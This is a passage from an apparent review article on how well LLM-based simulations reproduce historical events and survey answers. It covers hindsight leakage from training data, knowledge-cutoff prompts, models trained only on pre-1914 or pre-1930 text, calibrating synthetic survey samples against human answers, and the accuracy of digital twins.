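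Any replay that feeds real news or messages to its agents could leak later information into earlier prompts. Wang's check for such leaks takes little compute. A program replaces everything after a chosen day with random data, replays the model's recorded answers, and confirms that every prompt up to that day is unchanged. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted, as long as the agent made a decision on the chosen days. It can't detect hindsight in a persona's wording or in the model's memory.

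### Hiding the names

Hua and colleagues tested whether disguising the countries had kept the models from repeating the history of 1914 from memory. They ran a second version with real names and told the agents to replicate the historical record. All three models reached the maximum alliance score of 97.43 and a mobilisation score of 100. The named agents settled into the historical blocs within about two rounds, and the results hardly varied between runs or models. The disguised agents varied a lot and signed treaties with no historical counterpart. Hua and colleagues conclude that the disguised agents were reasoning from their profiles.

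The comparison changes two things at once, the names and the instructions:

| | Disguised countries | Named countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told to help their country win and survive | Main simulation | Missing |
| Told to replicate history | Missing | Memory test |

Repeating history when told to shows that a model can recall the history and follow instructions, but not what effect the names have without that instruction. The scoring also differed, since the main simulation was scored after six rounds and the memory test after two.

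Filling in the top right cell would help but might not be conclusive. If named agents with ordinary instructions behaved like the disguised ones, either the names have no effect or the model recognised the war despite the disguise. A more direct check is to show the model the disguised profiles and ask which war they describe. Many readers would recognise Britain from its disguised sample profile, which mentions a small island with large colonies, 46 million people and the strongest navy in the world.

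The disguised runs varied, which is reasonable evidence that the model was not reciting the war from start to finish, but it could still have recognised the war and improvised the details. A low score does not rule out memory either. The named agents scored only 13 to 19 for declarations of war, compared with 54.6 for GPT-4's disguised agents, because they declared wars from the whole conflict instead of its first weeks.

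Hua and colleagues also tried to overwrite the model's memory. They trained GPT-3.5 further (fine-tuned it) on 108 questions and answers from a world in which Austria-Hungary never declared war and the First World War did not happen. They reasoned that if the simulation relied on memory, at least some of the next seven runs should end in peace, but a world war still broke out.

This is weak evidence against recall. The model was trained on a huge amount of text about the real war, and fine-tuning on 108 items may change its answers to direct questions without affecting much else. The sample items use real names, so if the disguise works, the simulation may never trigger the new "facts". GPT-3.5 was also the wrong model to test. It scored 7.83 for declarations of war, with Britain fighting France in one run, so there was little sign of accurate memory to remove. Since it had produced a world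 war in every run before the fine-tuning, another seven wars may only reflect a tendency to produce them.

Another test for memory is to change a fact that ought to matter. In a simulation, Hua and colleagues cut Germany's army and navy to about a third of their size and tripled France's. Germany entered the war no later than before, and France was no more willing to declare war. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) altered or removed the news, prices and company data shown to five trading agents, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. One would expect both results from a model that has memorised the outcome. But an agent that gives little weight to numbers would respond in the same way, and where only a few answers are possible, many will match by chance. Making the same changes to events that could not have been in the model's training data would show how often its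 answers stay the same when memory cannot be the reason.

Sometimes a model remembers the events it is tested on but doesn't use that memory. Wang compared 43 pairs of trading runs that differed in whether the agent saw real company names and dates. Agents that saw them earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mostly because they followed the market more closely. There was no sign that they picked better shares. Names did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts either, although it remembered 2022 well. Wang warns that this may not hold for other tasks, and recommends reporting what the model remembers alongside its scores.

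### Telling the model to forget

Many replays rely on an instruction such as "It is June 1914 and you know nothing of later events". *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such instructions work on nine models, using 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models' knowledge cutoffs ranged from April 2024 to January 2025. Of the questions, 201 were settled before the earliest cutoff, so every model could have read the answers, and the other 276 were settled after the latest cutoff, so no model could have read them.

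The researchers told the models to use only information from before 1 January 2023. They scored each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

B = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models should do about equally well on both sets of questions.

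The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions. It worked best for business questions, where it removed 91%, and worst for politics and geopolitics, where it removed 33%. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If they are right, this is a problem for replays of wars and elections, which are among the most heavily reported events.

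Human forecasters on the website scored almost the same on both sets (0.232 and 0.243), which suggests that the newer questions were not much harder. The paper compares this difference of 0.011 with one of 0.13 for the models, which seems to be their gap before the instruction. With the instruction, the models' gap was still about 0.07, more than six times the human gap.

Some leaks were obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, answered 100%, and explained that Turkey's parliament had ratified the accession. Most leaks didn't show in the models' written reasoning. When the models reasoned in writing under the instruction, more than 98% of the texts didn't mention anything after the cutoff, yet the gap remained. Models trained to reason mentioned later events least often but had the largest gaps. Researchers therefore can't use a simulated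 diplomat's written reasoning to confirm that the model isn't drawing on knowledge of later events.

Better prompts help models keep to an assigned cutoff date. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate the cutoff in one short sentence, then recall a few relevant facts from before it, with their dates. They tested this on 900 historical events from the 13th century onwards, asking whether each event had ever occurred, given a cutoff zero to nine years before it. For Llama 3.3 70B, the success rate rose from 72.0% with a plain instruction to 89.5% with both steps.

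In this test the correct answer under a cutoff is always "no", so a prompt that merely made the model say "no" more often would also raise the score. The test could rule this out by adding events from before the cutoff, to which the model should still say "yes".

Asai and colleagues also used questions that depend on a later event without asking about it directly, which is closer to what happens in a simulation. A model simulating Germany, for example, has to decide whether to mobilise, not say whether the First World War took place. On these questions, the best prompt for each model raised the share of correct answers from 39% to 59% for Llama, from 51% to 66% for GPT-4o and from 62% to 71% for gpt-oss-120b. Even with these prompts, 29% to 41% of the answers were wrong.

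Asking GPT-4o to think step by step, without the recall steps, cut its success on these questions from 51% to 25%. Asai and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning brings up relevant facts from after the cutoff. Many simulations use this kind of reasoning, including the one by Hua and colleagues, whose agents analyse allies and enemies before they act. In the Metaculus study, written reasoning made little difference once the models had been told the cutoff, so the effect probably depends on the task. Neither study tested simulated people, and a detailed persona might suppress later knowledge more or less effectively than an instruction alone.

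### Testing only after the knowledge cutoff

A model can't remember an event that happened after its training text ends. Trading agents are convenient for measuring how much memory affects test results, because markets provide a daily record and a numerical result. These agents are meant to make money rather than imitate people, as most simulations do, but memory can distort their tests in the same way.

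Li, Zeng and colleagues ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. They tested the agents on two six-month periods in which the market rose by almost the same amount, 13.79% in 2021 and 13.35% in 2024. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. GPT-4o and two other models could also answer 85% to 93% of questions about past prices and market events, depending on the type of question. The researchers conclude that the agents were recalling market history.

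Leakage is a plausible explanation for the drop, but with one period on each side of the cutoff, the drop alone can't separate leakage from changed conditions. Two periods with the same overall market return can differ in which shares rose, how violently prices moved and how long trends lasted. Wang's results show how much this can matter. They include three strategies that use no language model:

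| Strategy | Return in 2020 | Return in 2026, to 11 November | Fall in return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fund that tracks the S&P 500 index | 17.2% | 12.1% | 30% |
| Trend-following rule | 67.4% | 19.0% | 72% |
| Equal holdings of 56 large companies | 40.1% | 11.4% | 72% |

The last two lost as large a share of their returns as the worst agent in *Profit Mirage*, even though they have no memory. The comparison is a little unfair, because Li, Zeng and colleagues compared periods with more similar market returns than these two years. Wang also introduced some hindsight by picking 56 companies that are large today. Still, a drop of this size can happen without any leakage. Running a memoryless strategy in both periods would show how much of the agents' decline also occurs without memory.

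Wang's own agents showed no sign of skill before or after their cutoffs. In 91 runs of six models, Wang subtracted from the agents' returns what an investor would have earned by holding the market and a few well-known types of share. The remaining return was not statistically significant in any run, including those in 2020 and 2022, which the models could have remembered. But its standard error was typically 7.2% a year, so a single run could reveal only a very large benefit from memory.

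A better design gives the same events to models with different cutoffs. Li, Wang and colleagues did this with questions from the last three months of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither model could know about, GPT-5.1 did better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. The models' cutoffs are four months apart, and each model got abruptly worse at its own cutoff. Changed conditions would have affected both models at the same time, so this is much stronger evidence of leakage than one drop in one model.

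The difficulty is finding enough usable events. The best models tend to have the latest training cutoffs, and a fair comparison needs events that happened after every model's cutoff. Three of Wang's six models had a cutoff that fell inside the 2026 test period. Markets produce new data every day, but a researcher who wants a new diplomatic crisis similar to July 1914 may wait for decades. Events also stop being usable, because the next generation of models will have been trained on accounts of them. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913* that a model's real cutoff can differ from the one its developer reports, so events shortly after the official date may still be in its training data.

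### Training only on old text

For older events, researchers can train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date, but such models are small by current standards.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Tokens in the training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1914 | 1914 | 0.8 billion | 26.5 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | 4 billion | 80 billion |
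| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

The training data of a model of this kind contains no modern social science, so if its agents reproduced a finding from the 1970s, recall of the publication could not explain the result. Models like Ranke-4B also come with several cutoffs, so researchers could simulate July 1914 with a version whose training data ends in 1913 and again with one whose data ends after the war. Comparing the results would give a fairly direct estimate of the effect of hindsight, though the later version would also have been trained on more text.

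It is hard to keep later text out of a model's training data. Luo and colleagues, who built TypewriterLM, report that Talkie could name the American president of 1936 despite its 1930 cutoff. Their own model had also learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to journals whose later volumes were included because the library catalogue dated each journal by its first volume. Kocur (2026), who describes a set of Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX*, found similar problems in text that was supposed to end in 1918. One source classified works by literary period, so the corpus included 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that later text from this source makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of the corpus.

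To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked several of these models about 1,744 historical events. Answers from the conversational version of Talkie showed some knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, and those from TypewriterLM at most 0.6%. These rates are low partly because the models recall little about history in general. Under the same lenient marking, the rates for events before the cutoff were 53% for Talkie and about 20% for TypewriterLM. Modern attitudes are harder to measure than facts, and they may enter when developers use a current model to train the older one to hold a conversation. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing only answers built from the words of a historical passage, plus a short list of function words.

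A model trained only on old text does not know what happened later, but it is also weaker. On a multiple-choice test of easy school science, TypewriterLM got 43% right, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, got 77%. This matters for replays because some models failed in the 1914 simulation through poor reasoning. Hua and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude-2 could not work out that an enemy's enemy might be an ally. If a model trained only on old text failed to produce the war, researchers would not know whether the war had been avoidable or the model had reasoned badly.

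### Sounding like the past

Adapting a modern model is much cheaper, and Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested how well this works in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They first had models continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, then used a separate model to estimate each continuation's date. GPT-4o's continuations looked like 21st-century prose even when it was given 20 examples of the older style. Continuations from GPT-1914, and from a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 2,000 period passages, received estimated dates close to the correct ones.

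They then chose 250 topics that people understood differently in that period. One was beri-beri, which many doctors blamed on a fungus before they knew it was a vitamin deficiency. Three experts tried to judge whether each answer was plausible for 1914. They found this difficult, often had to look things up, and agreed with each other only moderately. Deciding how much prejudice to expect from a writer in 1914 was one of the harder problems.

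An easier task gave clearer results. A new group of experts saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a real period source:

| Source of the answer | Share of choices |
| --- | --- |
| Real prose, 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on period text | 30% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 4% |

A model fine-tuned on about 200 passages, at a cost of $29.50, produced prose that fooled the experts fairly often, but they still preferred the real prose by almost two to one. The test did not include GPT-1914, whose answers are less coherent.

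In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as a nationalist Indian historian writing in 1922. They scored models in two ways. In one, they gave the model a set of ready-made answers and checked whether it assigned the highest probability to the authentic one. In the other, the model wrote a new answer, and a language model compared it with authentic and inferior ones.

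These are the scores, out of 100, on questions that call for a passage suited to its time and author. The two columns use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Model | Scoring given answers | Writing new answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talkie, basic version | 24.9 | 12.6 |
| Talkie, conversational version | 23.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.8 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | not tested | 71.7 |
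| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 71.4 |
| Average authentic answer | – | 90 |

Talkie does best when the task is to assign probabilities to given answers. Modern models can do worse than chance because they assign higher probability to wrong answers in a modern style than to the authentic ones. In free writing, the big commercial models do best by far, although their prose still reads as pastiche. They use "thee" and "thou" where no Victorian novelist would have, and make women too pious. But when Underwood, Qiu and colleagues showed reasoning models their own weak answers next to authentic ones, the models chose the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time.

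The difference between the two scores matters because a simulated population's results depend on how often each answer occurs. Writing well shows only that a model can produce one suitable answer, perhaps after long deliberation. A model that writes a convincing suffragist and a convincing opponent of women's suffrage may still produce them in the wrong proportions. The score for given answers is closer to what researchers need, but no model does well on it yet. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues say that no model they tested is a firm enough foundation for studying how attitudes varied over time.

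A convincing period voice also does not show that a model lacks information about later events. GPT-6 Astra can usually write prose that a trained classifier dates to within a few years of the target, even though its training data includes accounts of both world wars.

### Whose writing survives

Even a perfect model of old text would model only what people wrote down and libraries kept. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of TypewriterLM's training text, and parliamentary debates make up another 0.36%. The proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, are probably the nearest thing in the collection to the speech of ordinary Londoners, but they make up only 0.07%. Almost all the text comes from the United States and Britain.

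The test in *Chronologic* has the same problem. It deliberately includes female authors, the life story of a man who had once been enslaved, and books printed in English in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. But *Chronologic* acknowledges that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites, and that a test for a model of people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would be very difficult to build. A model could get full marks on the existing test and still misrepresent most people alive at the time.

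*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) sensibly distinguishes its finding about people alive today from claims about people in the past. In the study, 240 people talked to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted its moral judgements. Talking to Talkie did more to weaken the common belief that people used to be more moral. The researchers could question these participants before and after the conversation, but they state that such a conversation does not establish what people in 1930 believed.

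For a modern population, researchers can at least compare a biased sample with a representative survey and adjust for the difference. Representative opinion polls only became established in the 1930s, so researchers studying 1913 have no such survey to adjust to.

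## Calibrating on earlier surveys and experiments, then extrapolating

When the simulated population is alive today, researchers can correct a simulation as well as check it. They ask simulated people questions that real people have already answered, measure the error and adjust for it. Then they simulate answers to a question nobody has asked and assume that the same adjustment applies. The statistics are sound when the human and simulated answers are to the same question, but applying the adjustment to a new question is much riskier.

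### Correcting a simulation with paired human answers

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, use a method called prediction-powered inference. A small group of n people answer the question, and the model predicts each person's answer from characteristics such as age and education. This is the paired sample. For a much larger group of N people, such as those in a census file, researchers know the characteristics but have only the model's predictions. The corrected estimate is

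μ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ − f(xᵢ)]

where f(x) is the prediction for a person with characteristics x, and y is a real answer. The first part is the simulated mean in the large group. The second is the average human-minus-simulated difference in the paired sample.

Suppose 62% of the simulated answers in the large group favour a policy. In the paired sample, 60% of the simulated answers favour it, compared with 51% of the human answers. The model overstates support by nine points there, so the corrected estimate for the large group is 62 + (51 − 60) = 53%.

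The same sum can be written as 51 + (62 − 60), which starts from the human result and adds the simulated difference of two points, because the paired sample seems slightly less favourable than the population. A model that overstated support by a further ten points everywhere would still give 53%, because the extra error would cancel out.

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, is approximately

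SE = √( Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n )

Suppose the paired sample has 400 people and the large group has 10,000. If the model predicts the right answer for 80% of the paired sample, the standard error is √(0.236/10,000 + 0.192/400), or 2.2 percentage points. The 400 human answers alone would give 2.5 points, so the simulation helps a little. If the model is right for only 71% of the paired sample, the standard error rises to 2.7 points, which is worse than using the human answers alone. With these numbers, the model has to be right about 75% of the time to improve the estimate. Giving the predictions less weight in both parts of the formula can avoid the loss of precision.

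The gain depends on R², the share of the variation in human answers that the predictions account for. If the large group is big enough and the predictions are well scaled, n interviews give the precision of n/(1 − R²) interviews. With an R² of 0.10, for example, 1,000 interviews give the precision of about 1,111.

Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, the General Social Survey and the National Health Interview Survey. Conventional statistical models trained on survey data raised the effective sample size by about 7–12% for estimates of averages, and LLMs raised it by less. Gains were also generally smaller for opinions than for health, and for regression coefficients (such as the difference that a year of education makes) than for averages.

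All of this requires human answers to the question. If n is 0, the second part of the formula is zero divided by zero, so the correction and its standard error are undefined. Wei and Zhu also require both groups to represent the same population, and say that the method is meant to improve precision, not to justify extrapolating to a different population. A researcher whose question hasn't been put to people has to borrow the nine-point correction from another question. The standard error formula doesn't cover the main uncertainty in that step, which is whether the model's error is the same on both questions.

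### How far off silicon samples are

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measure a simulator's accuracy in real respondents. A simulator is worth r respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as asking r people chosen at random:

r = V/G

V is the average variance of one person's answer, and G is the simulator's mean squared error. The researchers gave sixteen language models a description of a population and asked what percentage would choose each option. They used 961 questions from seven survey programmes and another 250 from polls in October and November 2026, after every model had been trained.

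The models predicted the older survey results as accurately as a sample of 6 to 23 respondents would, and the new poll results as accurately as a sample of 7 to 49. On a question where people split 60 to 40, asking 23 people gives a typical error of about ten percentage points, and asking 49 gives about seven. Simulating sixteen separate personas did not consistently beat asking the model for the percentages. On the older surveys, using the real answer to the same question from a different population was as accurate as sampling 10 respondents, which was better than any of the five open models.

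The errors also vary widely between questions. The best model did better than its average of 23 respondents on three out of four questions, but the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of its squared error. Someone with a single important question can't tell from the average whether the model will do badly on it.

Simulations seem to be more accurate on familiar questions. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that the synthetic system THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. A researcher who had checked the system only on presidential approval would have overestimated its accuracy on those questions.

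For *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff invited other researchers to submit questions, then put them to 2,000 American adults and a matching synthetic sample. The synthetic sample failed to reproduce the human pattern of answers on political and non-political questions alike. Verasight, the company behind both reports, sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in these results. But inviting outsiders to submit the questions makes it harder to pick ones that suit a particular conclusion.

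Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* also compared synthetic polls with real ones in 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. With only 14 races, one or two bad misses could account for the difference.

The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, compared high-quality opinion polls with answers from digital twins, each an agent built from data about one real person and meant to answer as that person would. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A separate chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues,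 2026), reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

A single correction for the whole sample can't repair errors like these. If a simulation puts Democrats at 95% and Republicans at 15% when the real figures are 80% and 30%, the average of the two groups is already right, and subtracting a few points from everyone would make that average wrong. The researchers would need a separate correction for each group, and enough human answers from each group to estimate it.

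### Accuracy relative to human repeatability

Earlier results for digital twins were more encouraging. Park and colleagues built agents of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again.

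There is a good reason for dividing by human repeatability. People change their minds, misread questions and tick the wrong box, and an agent should not lose marks for failing to predict that. If people repeat 80% of their answers and their agents match 68%, the relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. (Repeatability also limits how strongly any prediction can correlate with people's answers.)

The ratio can still make an agent look better than it is, because it does not subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. Suppose 65% of people give the most common answer to each question. An agent that always gave that answer, without using any information about the individual, would have a relative accuracy of 65/80, or 81%. The 85% is impressive only if simpler methods do much worse on the same questions.

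Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building digital twins of more than 2,000 people, gave a similar result. Twins built from people's answers to over 500 questions were 72% accurate on held-out questions, which is 88% of people's own repeatability of about 82%. Peng and colleagues point out that this first test did not compare the twins with personas containing only demographic facts, and that the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in humans.

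Both projects used well-known surveys and experiments, so leakage may have improved their results. Bang and colleagues found signs of it in the General Social Survey, which Park and colleagues also used. Claude Fable 5.2's answers were as informative as those of 345 respondents on that survey's questions, compared with 13 to 79 on the other six programmes.

Relative figures can be constructed in very different ways. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) reports that simulated consumers in a study by the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs reached about 90% of human test–retest reliability. This measures how closely people's answers agree when they answer the same question again. The human data came from 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products, with 9,300 responses in total.

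Instead of asking the simulated consumers for a number from 1 to 5, the researchers had them write how they felt about buying the product and then converted the text into a rating:

1. The model writes a short answer in character, such as "I might try it if it isn't too expensive."
2. A second program turns the answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
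3. The program does the same for reference statements that express each point on the scale, from certainly not buying the product to certainly buying it.
4. It compares the answer with each reference statement and spreads the answer over the scale according to the similarities.

The answer above might become a weight of 30% on a rating of 3, 50% on a 4 and 20% on a 5, which averages 3.9. The researchers can then average over all the simulated consumers to score each product, and rank the products by score.

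The 90% refers to this ranking. If the rankings from two rounds of human surveys had a correlation of 0.80, a score of 90% would mean that the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.72. The 90% is not the share of people's answers that the model predicted correctly. A simulation could rank the products well and still be wrong about most individuals, or rate every product a full point too high.

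The study did check the second possibility, and found that the simulated and human distributions had a similarity above 0.85 on a measure based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, where 1 means identical. A company deciding which of several toothpastes to develop may need only a good ranking. But all 57 surveys were about personal-care products, so the result is not strong evidence about cars or medicines, let alone public policy.

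### Digital twins in new studies

Peng and colleagues invited the people in Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new, preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation. They then gave the same questions to their digital twins. In total, 1,784 different people took part.

They measured accuracy by dividing the average distance between a twin's answer and its human's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the humans' answers and their twins' answers for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins who did too.

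| Information the model had about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model more than 500 of a person's answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over giving it no information about the person. The improvement over giving it demographic facts was 0.002, which was not statistically significant. The answers helped more with telling people apart, but the correlation of 0.2 was still weak.

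Relative accuracy can also make predictions look better than they are. Dividing these accuracies by the 82% repeatability from the earlier dataset gives 91% for the full twins, 90% for the model with no information about anyone, and 77% for random answers. The repeatability comes from different questions, so this is only a rough illustration.

Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. Nearly everyone rates being treated honestly higher than being robbed, so even a generic agent would get a high correlation across such questions. Most social scientists want to know who is more likely to buy or vote for something, which requires a correlation across people.

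The twins' group averages differed from the humans' by 0.35 standard deviations on average. Peng and colleagues estimate that a sample of only ten people would be about as accurate. Bang and colleagues found results in the same range using very different methods.

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distort human behaviour:

- They are too alike. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
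- They rely on stereotypes. The full twins' answers were much closer to those of agents with only demographic facts than to those of the real people.
- They represent some people better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious attendance.
- They lean towards certain views. The twins were more trusting of other people than their humans were, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and more comfortable with hiring by algorithm.
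- They are too rational and too well informed. They tended to have perfect knowledge when a question had a correct answer.

Part of the evidence for the first two points is weaker than it looks. On average, the full twins' answers differed from the humans' by 0.252 of the scale, and from the answers of the model with no personal information by only 0.175. But with a repeatability of 82%, people's own answers would differ by about 0.18 from one occasion to another, so even a perfect twin could be that far from its human. The lack of variation among the twins is better evidence that they are too alike.

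Suchecki and Florès studied the same problem with 14,000 agents, each based on a respondent to the European Social Survey in one of 28 countries. They compared the agents' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. Respondents' profiles accounted for 19% of the variation in human answers. On the same scale, the profiles produced more than three times as much variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and more than twice as much in GPT-5-mini's. The models answer as if a person's profile determined their opinions, although people with the same profile often disagree.

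The agents' answers correlated at 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the individuals they were based on. Even the best possible prediction from the profile would reach only about 0.44, the square root of 0.19, so much of the shortfall comes from how little information a profile contains about a person. Running the model again didn't restore the missing differences between individuals, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the profile leaves unexplained. Correcting the average wouldn't restore them either.

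### Borrowing a correction from another question

If nobody has asked the new question, researchers can use the error on a related one. Suppose the simulation predicts 70% support on the new question. On a related question, it predicted 60% and the real figure was 51%. Subtracting nine points gives 61%. Bang and colleagues call this an anchor, and show when it should help. If the simulator's errors on the two questions are equally large on average and have a correlation of ρ, the squared error after the correction is

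2(1 − ρ) × the squared error before it

At a correlation of 0.8, the borrowed correction removes 60% of the squared error. At 0.5, it makes no difference, and at 0.3 it makes the squared error 40% larger. Researchers can estimate the correlation from pairs of questions that people have already answered, but they have to assume that it also holds for the new question.

Giving the model real answers in the prompt is a less rigid way of doing the same thing. Bang and colleagues tried this with weekly American polls that took place after the models' training. They compared prompts with about 29 answers from different sources:

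| Real answers in the prompt | Worth of Claude Fable 5.2 | Worth of GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 24 |
| Other pollsters, same week | 31 | 27 |
| Same poll, previous week | 33 | 27 |
| Same poll, same week | 54 | 49 |

Adding answers to other questions from the same survey to the prompt nearly doubled the number of respondents the models were worth, while equally recent answers from other surveys barely helped. Much of the benefit came from very similar questions, such as ratings of several politicians on the same scale. When the prompt included one of these, the number of respondents the strongest models were worth rose more than fivefold. Without one, four strong models gained 28–41% and the other nine gained 2–19%.

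Corrections seem to transfer well from a whole population to its subgroups. For a demographic or political subgroup, the strongest model alone was as accurate as a sample of 27 respondents from that group, and the poll's overall result was as accurate as a sample of 15. When the prompt included the overall result, the model was as accurate as a sample of 163, which has a typical error of about four percentage points on an evenly split question. This is the best result for calibration in these tests. It would be useful to a pollster with too few respondents from a small group, though it still requires a poll to supply the overall result.

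An earlier poll on the same question works better still. For 44 questions that were asked again within five weeks, the earlier poll alone was as informative as 286 respondents, and combining it with a simulation that had not seen it added at most 1%. Researchers who want to show that a simulation is useful for an ongoing survey should therefore compare it with the survey's last result, which is available at no extra cost.

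Some kinds of calibration also transfer to a completely new survey. Bang and colleagues estimated how much weight to give the models on six survey programmes, then used those weights on a seventh. Adding the simulation to 5 real respondents was as accurate as using 29 real respondents alone, and adding it to 100 was as accurate as using 123. This could help someone with many new questions and a small budget for interviews, but the benefit is an average and doesn't guarantee the accuracy of any particular answer.

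Accuracy can also differ between populations. Even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents on questions from Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and GlobalOpinionQA, which cover many countries that are underrepresented online. In C. Wang's analysis of the European Social Survey, described by Suchecki and Florès, simulated and real country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 when personas did not name the country and 0.52 when they did. A simulation that performs well in one country may therefore lack information it needs for another. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) also argues against replacing real answers with personas outside the domain of the personas' data.

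Experiments can be easier to extrapolate when the model's error is the same in both groups, because researchers are interested in the difference between them. If a model overstates support by nine points in both, the error cancels out. But a new treatment can change the error as well as the behaviour. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. They also did not show the compromise effect, in which people favour a middle option.

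The default effect is people's tendency to keep whatever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one, probably because the classic one was described in the model's training data. A researcher who had validated the twins on the classic experiment would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the new one. Validation on published experiments is therefore weak evidence that a simulation will be accurate in new ones, unless it includes some that are unfamiliar to the model.

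### Putting a limit on the error

A simulator's worth is an average over questions, but researchers can also try to bound its error on a single new question. Conformal prediction is a general statistical method for doing this. They test the simulator on, say, 99 questions with known answers and sort its errors from smallest to largest. If the new question is effectively a random draw from the same pool, there is at least a 95% chance that the simulator's error on it will be no larger than the 95th error on the list.

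This works even if nobody understands why the simulator makes mistakes, but the limit may be too wide to be useful. For the best model on the older surveys, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the squared error, which implies typical errors of over 20 points on those questions if opinion is fairly evenly split. A limit that covers 95% of questions would probably be around 20 points.

The random draw is the bigger problem, because people usually simulate a question when something about it is new, such as a policy no country has tried. The errors on ninety-nine questions about existing policies may be a poor guide to the error in that case. Holding out whole topics can help. Researchers who calibrate on health and education and then test on immigration can at least see how much the error grows when the subject changes. They would want to repeat this for many topics, since any one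 might be unusually easy.

### Whether better data, models or training would help

Defenders of simulation can reasonably reply that many of the disappointing results come from weak models or personas with too little detail. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) used LLMs to predict people's incomes and how much money they would accept to give up various goods. Giving the models detailed information beyond demographics improved accuracy significantly. Fine-tuning and retrieving relevant data for each prediction improved it further, while changing the prompting strategy made little difference. Accuracy still varied between goods and demographic groups.

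Whether extra personal data helps depends on what researchers want to predict. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the additional answers helped somewhat in telling people apart but hardly improved accuracy. A summary a tenth as long did about as well as the full set of answers. The data may have had too little to do with the new questions. Bang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because answers to closely related questions helped far more than other recent answers did.

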